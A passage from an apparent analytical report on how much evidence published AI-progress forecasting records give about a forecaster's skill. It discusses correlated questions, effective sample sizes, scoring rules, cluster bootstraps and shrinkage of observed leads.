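This noise lowers the correlation with other questions without making the forecasting record better evidence of foresight. Whether METR's published figure passes 24 hours depends partly on the pace of AI progress and partly on the luck of which long tasks are in the suite.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none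 of the designs useful. Questions about coding and questions about research judgement may therefore be less alike than their shared subject suggests.

### Money, use and politics

Questions about revenue, adoption, computing power, public concern and regulation depend on more than capability. In the 2025 survey, most benchmark scores were close to their median forecasts, but the combined revenue of three AI companies was almost double its median forecast and public concern was less than a third of its own. Errors in the benchmark forecasts therefore can't explain the error in the revenue forecast. Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, when many forecasters had been extrapolating two- to threefold growth.

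Computing power has grown more steadily than capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a period that includes the changes in capability and loss described above. Construction plans and chip orders are fixed well in advance, so strong benchmark results in one month can have little effect on that year's total. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but use and capability would correlate simply because both are rising over time.

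Even the sign of the correlation between regulation and AI progress is uncertain. Faster progress might bring stricter rules sooner, in which case an adviser who expects both would look right twice. But it might also delay model releases. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not go past each one until they can monitor their models well enough. If laboratories adopted it, an unexpectedly fast fall in loss would make "Will the next model come out by June?" less likely to resolve yes.

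### An illustrative range

The correlation for a mixed list of AI questions has to come from assumptions. Suppose half the questions are about capability and half are about everything else. The first three rows of the table are guesses at the correlation between surprises in the underlying quantities. The last row converts these guesses to correlations between yes-or-no answers with even odds, then averages them over all pairs of questions.

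| Correlation between | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures of capability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A measure of capability and another measure | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two other measures | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Average pair of yes-or-no answers** | **0.06** | **0.16** | **0.30** |

The high case assumes that capability surprises are almost as closely related to each other as benchmark scores are. The middle case assumes that a shared pace of progress accounts for half of the variance in each surprise. The low case assumes that most surprises are specific to a laboratory, a type of task or a noisy measurement.

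The year-to-year swing in the share of yes answers gives a rough check on the correlation *r*. If every question has a 50% chance of resolving yes, the shared driver moves that share by about 0.5 × √*r*. A correlation of 0.01 implies swings of only 5 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a year like 2024, when the pace of progress on several measures at least doubled. A correlation of 0.5 implies swings of 35 points, so in most years the great majority of questions would resolve the same way. That seems too much for a list that includes revenue, chip supply and opinion polls.

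After rounding, the range is 0.05 to 0.3. The next table gives the effective sample sizes for one year of questions, using the formulas from the discussion of shared drivers. Its figures are illustrative and depend on the guesses above.

| Correlation | Typical swing in share of yes | 50 questions, all bullish | 200 questions, all bullish | 50 questions, 80% bullish | 200 questions, 80% bullish |
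|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 points | 14 | 18 | 27 | 44 |
| 0.15 | 19 points | 6.0 | 6.5 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 27 points | 3.2 | 3.3 | 8 | 9 |

The last two columns assume that the adviser is more cautious than the market on one question in five, spread evenly over the topics.

If the correlation between questions is 0.15, an adviser who is more bullish than the market on every question adds the equivalent of half an independent question by going from 50 questions to 200. Being more cautious than the market on ten of the original 50 would add the equivalent of about eight.

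A list of only capability questions would provide less independent evidence. Under the same guesses, the average correlation between their answers would be between 0.13 and 0.49, so 50 of them would count as two to seven independent questions for a bullish adviser. Adding questions about revenue or regulation would raise that number, but only because they would test the adviser on subjects other than capabilities.

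## What published records of AI progress forecasts can show

Few published records of AI forecasts contain even 50 resolved questions, and most have no market price to use as a baseline. They are therefore better evidence of how crowds go wrong than of who is skilled, for which they are weak evidence. Crowds often underestimate how fast AI's abilities will grow and sometimes expect its effects too soon.

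### Metaculus's early AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus scored its Community Prediction on every resolved AI question, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numerical ones. The crowd's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207. A critic had found 0.237 on a smaller set and called that close to chance, since always saying 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than 0.207 on an event with a probability between 30% and 70%. In its simulation, a crowd whose probabilities were all correct scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

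The crowd probably did beat a constant forecast of 50%, but the margin is too small to be strong evidence. If the crowd's probabilities were right and typically lay about 21 points from 50%, the standard error for 64 independent questions is about 0.024, so the lead of 0.043 is 1.8 standard errors. An average correlation of 0.004 between the score differences would take the lead below the 5% significance threshold. On the numerical questions, the crowd was clearly better than a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range, but that baseline, like the 50% forecast, is not hard to beat.

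The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament offered prize money, which may have encouraged more careful forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned it in 2019. It had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the platform's combined forecast when each question closed. The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range scores zero, and about 70% of the tournament forecasts did better than that.

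Across all 69 questions, the crowd showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, but it did within categories. It underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and may have slightly overestimated economic indicators. A forecaster more bullish than the crowd about everything would have done better on the benchmarks and worse on much of the rest.

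Prieto doubts that all these questions were really about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and six-month counts of papers may depend on when conferences are held. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after, so the tournament is more a historical record than a guide to today's forecasters. Prieto graded a crowd, so the results also can't show whether any one person was skilled.

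Prieto's review cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The crowd's errors may therefore not always have been in the same direction.

### Experts, superforecasters and the pace of AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An educated sample of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below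 the median participant.

The institute also used two baselines that need no human judgement, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

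The two groups disagreed widely about AI, and the experts' forecasts were more accurate. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
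| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, well above the 20 to 1 that a sequential test requires. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022, and two of them are about mathematics. If they were really one event, the evidence would be worth about as much as a single row, or between 2 and 4 to 1. The correct ratio must be somewhere between these extremes, but four outcomes are too few to estimate it.

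The climate questions are a reason to lean towards the lower figure. On these questions too, the experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so these results don't count against individual AI experts, but they suggest that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and that this optimism looks like insight when the field happens to speed up.

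Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. This result ought to worry the foundation most, because it means the record gave no support to either side of the dispute that the organisers most wanted to inform.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040, so most can't be scored for years, but progress on some of the short-range ones has already been faster than forecasters expected, as it was on the 2022 benchmarks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI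 Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The superforecasters are no longer more cautious than the experts. They expected AI to reach 80% reliability on eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the date the experts forecast. Among panellists who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts did. An adviser's reputation for expecting fast or slow AI progress can evidently go out of date within a few years, along with whatever the old record showed about that outlook.

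### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The most complete record of forecasts for a single year comes from a survey about 2025 that AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran with the AI Futures Project. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents were not a representative sample of opinion. According to Epoch AI, half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

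| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity risk medium or higher | 60% chance | Yes |
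| OpenAI rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk high | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates model autonomy risk medium or higher | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates persuasion risk high | 40% chance | None (category dropped) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

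Two of the five median forecasts for benchmarks were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasts for revenue and public concern were further off.

Some of the misses had as much to do with the questionnaire as with respondents' views of AI. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the organisers didn't know a US government institute had already measured a score of 45% on Cybench, so they told respondents that the best score was 35%. The revenue question started from $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low but closer to the outcome.

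Accuracy also depended on when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, while the survey was open, raising the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. Respondents who waited until January therefore had an advantage unrelated to judgement.

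Grading also involved choices. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its risk categories, but it counts as a yes in the final results. The median forecasts on the three resolved risk questions have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Without that one question, the score would be 0.141.

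Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. They gave 906 valid ranges across seven questions, and about 77% of these contained the outcome. That is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated respondents, but it averages over questions with very different rates, including 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 58% on revenue, and the 906 ranges were tested against only seven outcomes.

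#### Bulls and bears in the same survey

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the five benchmarks, the short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the long-timeline group averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39) and is tiny compared with the range of leaderboard scores, which is about −6 to 2.

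Even a statistically significant difference would have meant little, because the test only assesses whether a new group of people would show the same gap on the same five benchmarks. The comparison also leaves out revenue, which the short-timeline group may well have forecast better.

For someone who is consistently above or below the median forecast, the ten resolved questions carry as much information as 5.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, and 2.7 at a correlation of 0.3. Suppose luck alone gives a respondent an even chance of beating the median on each question. To pass a test at the 5% level, the respondent would have to win nine of ten independent questions, or all five of five. With three questions, no result could pass, because winning all three would happen by luck one time in eight.

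Even a top-ranked forecaster can have a mixed record. Ajeya Cotra finished third, ahead of more than 400 others. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and having forecast $17 billion in revenue, which was much too low.

### Scenarios and lists of predictions

Cotra then made ten qualitative predictions for 2026. For each of five fields, she chose one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports interim grades as of 13 August, made with a lot of help from two AI models.

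| Field | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | A new strategy game, at a top player's level | Not yet |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Not yet |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A longer film fit for a festival | Not yet |
| Game design | A simple two-hour game | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour game | Not yet |
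| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's impression is that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The ten outcomes can't confirm this. If the probabilities were right and the tasks independent, all five easier tasks would be done by the end of the year 33% of the time, and at least one of the harder ones 67% of the time. Grading in August also makes progress look faster, since a task can be finished early but can't be counted as failed before 31 December.

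The verdict on the mathematics paper alone could more than double Cotra's Brier score. AI systems had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that the systems could write up the work well enough for a journal. Suppose all five easier tasks succeed and the other harder ones fail. Cotra's score will be 0.04 if the paper counts as a failure and 0.10 if it counts as a success.

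One of the numerical forecasts that went with these predictions was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, which Cotra already considered clearly too conservative in early March. Cotra's forecasts were therefore mostly too high on benchmarks in 2025 and seem to have been too low on capability in 2026. This may suggest that Cotra doesn't consistently overestimate AI progress, or the two years may just have differed.

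#### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a single scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and progress then accelerates sharply. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) cites the project's own assessment that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 80%, a development that the scenario places a year ahead arrives after 15 months. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year at that time.

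Todd counts this among the most accurate forecasts, which is striking for such an extreme-sounding document, but it is harder to use as evidence of skill. The scenario described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median expectation, and it gave no probabilities for the steps that one could score. The steps also depend on one another. In the story, rapid improvement in AI agents speeds up research, raises revenue and draws governments' attention, so dozens of correct details might amount to one correct premise. The forecasters also did the grading themselves, though by reporting a figure below 100% they at least admitted that they were too fast.

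#### Sixty-nine forecasts without probabilities

The longest-running record is the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its writers have graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

A 48% success rate could come from an excellent forecaster or an ordinary one, depending on how likely the events seemed beforehand, and the report gives no probabilities. Its writers say that most of their predictions are for unlikely events. If a well-informed reader would have given each event a 30% chance, 33 hits are about three standard deviations more than that reader would have expected, which would be impressive. If the reader would have given each a 50% chance, 33 hits are slightly fewer than expected.

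The report's main advantage is that its predictions span eight years. If the years are independent and forecasts within a year have a correlation of 0.1, the 69 predictions count as about 39 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, they still count as 21. The record also offers a rare chance to check whether some years were unusually good or bad. With half credit for partial hits, yearly accuracy ran from 44% to 75%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the predictions were independent, with the same mix of grades, the standard deviation would be about 15 points. So there is no sign of a shared factor that made a year's predictions right or wrong together. This may be because the predictions don't all depend on fast progress. One of the worst recent misses was a forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Eight years are also too few to rule out a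 moderate correlation.

Here are the main records side by side. The effective sizes are for a forecaster who always leans in the same direction. Each record except the last counts as one period, which probably understates the Metaculus tournament's effective size.

| Record | Resolved AI questions | Baseline | Effective size at 0.1 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, to June 2023 | 69 | Even spread over the range | 9 | 3.2 |
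| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, main AI results | 4 | The rival group | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | 10 | Other respondents | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Cotra's ten predictions, 2026 | 10, once the year ends | None | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 69 | None, and no probabilities | 39 | 21 |

The record with the most independent evidence is the one that nobody can score properly.

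### Did almost everyone expect too little?

In an October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts, Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were the only group to overestimate it, by a little.

The examples of forecasters underestimating AI progress are strong. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also above average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised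 revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The finding therefore holds up for capability and revenue in this period, since noise could not plausibly explain the gap between 2054 and 2026. Three things limit how far it extends.

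It doesn't cover everything people forecast about AI. Todd grants that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Public concern has also grown less than respondents to the 2025 survey expected. A collection of different forecasts can even lead to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only one came true, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd used mostly survey medians and the ledger mostly headlines, so both can be correct about the forecasts they cover.

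The review's timing also biases it somewhat toward finding that forecasts were too low. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have been exceeded, but hardly any could yet have proved too high. Todd's own median forecast for revenue at leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

Company leaders may have been more than a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months, up to three times as long. A forecast that was three times too long would count as badly underestimating progress.

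Older records show that this pattern doesn't always hold. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey in which 352 AI scientists had forecast 32 milestones, and judged their expectations about right after six years. An earlier post on Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Together with the faint signs of excessive optimism in 2021 and the fairly accurate benchmark medians of 2025, these records suggest that the crowd was about right for long stretches but underestimated AI during bursts of fast progress, which is roughly what the model of fast and slow years would produce.

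### Were the bullish forecasters skilled?

During the bursts, anyone who expected faster progress than the crowd did well. The foundation wants to know whether they understood something that will help them again or just held one view about the pace of AI that happened to be correct.

The case that the bulls had skill starts with the reasons they gave. In March 2025, Todd named four sources of progress, which were larger training runs, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer and building them into agents, and argued that all four would keep working until 2028. Each could have stalled separately, and so far none has. A forecaster who gets a mechanism right shows more skill than one who only picks a high number. The bulls have also been right more than once, apparently for different reasons. The surprises of 2022 and 2023 came from language models before reasoning models existed,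 while much of the progress since 2024 has come from reasoning and agents. Their forecasts were also selective. Todd expected most of the economy to carry on as normal, which a reflexive bull would be unlikely to predict. When early forecasts proved too slow, Todd worked out why, and reports being more accurate from the end of 2025.

But Todd's explanation of those early errors is also the best evidence for the other reading. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or fade, and Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the two. If so, the forecasts on mathematics, programming and task length depended on one question. Those who expected the faster trend to continue did better on nearly every forecast, and someone who had picked that answer by tossing a coin would have done just as well. The prediction about the economy adds little evidence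 of skill, because most forecasters agreed with it.

The 2025 survey weakly supports the same conclusion. Capability grew about as fast that year as this group expected, and the people with the shortest timelines did no better than the rest. Insight into how AI works should have helped somewhat even in an ordinary year, whereas betting on fast progress helps only when most forecasters underestimate its speed.

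Overconfidence makes it even harder to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various outcomes in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half can contain the true answer, whatever happens. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. When forecasts are this spread out, some people will be close to the truth however AI develops, and they will be able to give a confident explanation for their forecasts.

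As a rough calculation, suppose a skilled forecaster is right about the pace of AI progress in each distinct period 75% of the time, and a guesser 50% of the time. Each correct call then favours skill by 1.5 to 1. If the bursts of progress in 2022–23 and 2025–26 count as two separate tests, calling both correctly favours skill by 2.25 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take eight correct calls in a row. Hardly anyone has a scored record that covers both bursts, so for most forecasters who correctly predicted fast progress, the figure is 1.5 to 1.

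That is some evidence of skill, and it would be unreasonable to prefer an adviser who missed both bursts, but it is much less evidence than the long list of beaten forecasts suggests. The evidence is firmer that betting on the recent trend in capability to continue has worked well since 2024, and the foundation can adopt that view without hiring anyone. The worst misses in Todd's record came from forecasting below the recent trend. Participants in the 2022 tournament also couldn't beat the rule of extending the trend. Forecasters still have to judge which trend to extend. Respondents to the 2025 survey who extended revenue growth of two or three times a year were wrong by billions.

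## Getting more evidence from a short record

Extending a trend takes little effort, but it gives no warning of when the trend will change direction, and proving that an adviser can foresee these changes could take decades. In the meantime, the foundation can ask better questions, analyse the answers more carefully, or test AI systems on past years. Only the tests on past years could supply new evidence about who judges the pace of AI well, but they are the easiest of the three to get wrong.

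### Asking for a number

Suppose a question asks whether the best score on a benchmark will be above 80% at the end of the year. The market expects a score of about 70%, and A expects 75%. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the market gives a 16% chance of passing 80% and A gives 31%. The benchmark score turns out to be 79%. A's forecast was closer, but A's Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.07. The difference would have been the same if the benchmark score had been 40%.

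The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole forecast. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, describe it as the Brier score integrated over all thresholds:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\right)^2dz.$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the result will be at most *z*, and *y* is the actual result. The bracketed term is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, and its units are those of the forecast, here percentage points. A scores better than the market if the result is 79% (3.0 versus 5.4) and worse if it is 40% (29.4 versus 24.4).

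If A's bell curve is exactly right, we can calculate how many independent questions of each kind A needs for an 80% chance of showing an edge.

| What A and the market forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the score passes 70% | 145 |
| Whether it passes 80% | 235 |
| Whether it passes 90% | 795 |
| The full distribution | 100 |

The last row is about the same for the CRPS and the log score. The gain over a well-placed threshold is modest, but nobody knows a year ahead which thresholds will be well placed.

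A common driver removes most of that gain. Suppose surprises in the underlying numbers have a correlation of 0.2 and A is bullish on all of them. Forty numeric forecasts for one year then carry as much information as 4.5 independent ones. Forty threshold questions with even odds carry as much as 4.2 independent numeric forecasts, because converting the numbers to yes-or-no outcomes also makes them less correlated. Numeric forecasts therefore help most when there are few questions or the thresholds are badly placed.

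Numeric questions also take more work than yes-or-no questions, because advisers have to state several quantiles instead of one probability, and a market has to offer enough thresholds to reconstruct its distribution. Scores in percentage points can't be averaged with scores in billions of dollars without rescaling. Differences in log score need no rescaling, but a single result that the adviser considered impossible makes the adviser's total log score infinitely bad. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) stays finite in that case, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out, and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the miss.

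Scoring numeric forecasts instead of yes-or-no forecasts can reverse the relationship between capability and accuracy. Merrill and colleagues had 28 language models forecast simulated games of Freeciv, an empire-building computer game. At the longest horizon, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was −0.42 on numeric forecasts, so more capable models tended to do worse. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, it was about +0.45. The correlation also became positive when the researchers converted the same numeric forecasts into threshold forecasts.

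The more capable models detected the growth in a series and raised the top of their range to follow it, so they did badly when the growth ended. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, the correlation was −0.62. In series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, it was +0.61. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, its output included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its medians still followed the trend and were roughly seven million times too high.

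AI revenue and time horizons have both grown exponentially. If an adviser's upper range is far too high, a record of threshold questions might not show it until growth slows.

Even a record of numeric forecasts contains little evidence about extremes, because "the number of exceedances is the sample size" (from the full title of *Comparing tail forecasts*, 2026). If an adviser is well calibrated, only about two of forty results should fall above their 95th percentile. Scoring only the extreme region may not help. In simulations in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), tests that used the log score of the whole distribution had competitive power.

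### Balancing bullish and cautious forecasts

Score differences on two questions tend to offset each other when the adviser is bullish on one and cautious on the other. The foundation can therefore get more evidence from a lopsided record by dropping some forecasts from the larger side. Suppose A answers 100 questions in a year, is more bullish than the market on 75 and more cautious on 25, and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1. The record is worth about 29 independent questions. If the foundation drops 50 of the bullish forecasts at random, the remaining 50 forecasts are worth about 56, because the surplus bullish forecasts mostly made A's score depend more on the pace of AI progress.

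The foundation has to drop them before it knows the outcomes, because otherwise it could discard whichever ones went badly. It could also ask for relative judgements, such as whether mathematics scores will rise by more than computer-use scores, or whether one laboratory will overtake another.

Making equal numbers of bullish and cautious forecasts doesn't guarantee that the shared driver cancels, because some questions respond to it more strongly. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), uses the example of students who share a teacher. Subtracting the class average removes the teacher's influence only if every student responds to it equally. Suppose the pace of AI produces a correlation of 0.3 between capability questions but only 0.05 between revenue questions. An adviser who is bullish on 20 capability questions and cautious on 20 revenue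 questions has a record worth about 21 independent questions. Someone bullish on all 40 has a record worth only 6, but even the mixed record cancels the driver only partly. Cancelling it fully would take about five revenue questions for every two on capability.

However, a balanced record does not measure A's judgement of the pace of AI progress, which the foundation may need most if it is deciding whether to spend its endowment over three years or thirty. The foundation should keep the dropped forecasts as a separate record of A's views on the pace, and measure that record's sample size in years.

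### Resampling whole clusters

A cluster bootstrap measures how uncertain a record is without assuming any particular correlation. It has four steps:

1. Before any outcomes are known, assign every question to a cluster, such as the year in which it resolves.
2. Calculate the adviser's score difference on each question.
3. Draw clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the real record, keeping all the questions in each one, and average their score differences.
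4. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the standard error.

Drawing single questions would make the average look too stable, as drawing single days from a weather record would. Fixing the clusters early matters because the choice of clusters can decide the result. Metaculus recommends committing to the whole analysis before collecting data, because afterwards one can usually find a scoring method that supports the outcome one prefers.

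The standard error can also come from a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives one for comparing two language models on clustered questions, which is equivalent to

$$\text{standard error}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{\text{questions in cluster}}(D_i-\bar D)\Big)^2}.$$

*Dᵢ* is the score difference on one question, *D̄* is the average over all *n* questions, and errors in the same direction add up in the inner sum. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was about three times the ordinary one. Many evaluations still don't account for clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. It resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.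 The software library *evalci* (2026) also resamples by cluster.

Suppose A answered 100 questions in each of four years, always saying 60% when the market said 50%. The events happened 80%, 75%, 45% and 70% of the time, so A's average score differences were +0.05, +0.04, −0.02 and +0.03. A's overall lead of 0.025 is more than five standard errors above zero if the 400 questions are treated as independent, but less than two if they are clustered by year.

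Even the clustered result overstates the certainty of A's lead. There are only 256 ways to draw four years in order, and 13 of them give A an average below zero, so the bootstrap puts the chance of such a lead by luck at about 5%. A *t*-test on the four yearly averages, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating their spread from only four numbers, gives 10%. If the third year had also been slightly positive, every artificial record would have favoured A and the bootstrap would have put the chance at zero, even though an adviser without skill who has an even chance each year wins four years running one time in 16.

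No number of clusters guarantees that the method is reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues report that 20 similar clusters can be enough, while 200 dissimilar ones can be too few. In one simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half of the data, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate approaching 50%. AI forecasting records could easily become that lopsided, because software now writes far more questions than people did a few years ago. Giving each year equal weight would prevent the latest year from dominating.

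Choosing the level of clustering also takes judgement. Clusters that are too small, such as one laboratory's releases when the whole industry moves together, cause false alarms, and adding questions to each cluster makes these more likely. Making clusters too large wastes information. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss the cautious option of using whichever level gives the largest standard error.

### Discounting a lead

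Once the foundation knows roughly how many independent questions a record is worth, it can estimate how much of a lead will last. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose the true edges of advisers have an average of zero and a standard deviation of *t*. An adviser's observed lead is their true edge plus noise with a variance of *s*²/*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of one score difference and *n* is the effective sample size. The foundation multiplies the observed lead by a weight *w* to estimate the true edge. The expected squared error of that estimate is

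$$(1-w)^2t^2+w^2\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the cost of discounting real skill, and the second is the cost of believing noise. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

$$w=\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2/n}.$$

If *t* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, a record worth 100 independent questions gets a weight of 0.5, and one worth 10 gets 0.09. If A leads the market by 0.03 on a record worth 10, the best estimate of A's edge is 0.0027. If B leads by 0.01 on a record worth 100, the best estimate of B's edge is 0.005. The foundation should prefer B, although A's observed lead is three times as large.

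Each lead is about one standard error above zero, so neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the advisers' true edges follow a bell curve, B has about a 58% chance of being the better adviser. That is enough to choose B if both advisers charge the same, but not enough to let B overrule everyone else.

If typical advisers are worse than the market by 0.01, as many forecasters are, the estimate of A's edge should move towards −0.01 instead of zero. The estimate then becomes −0.006, so we should expect A to lose to the market in future, even though A has beaten it so far.

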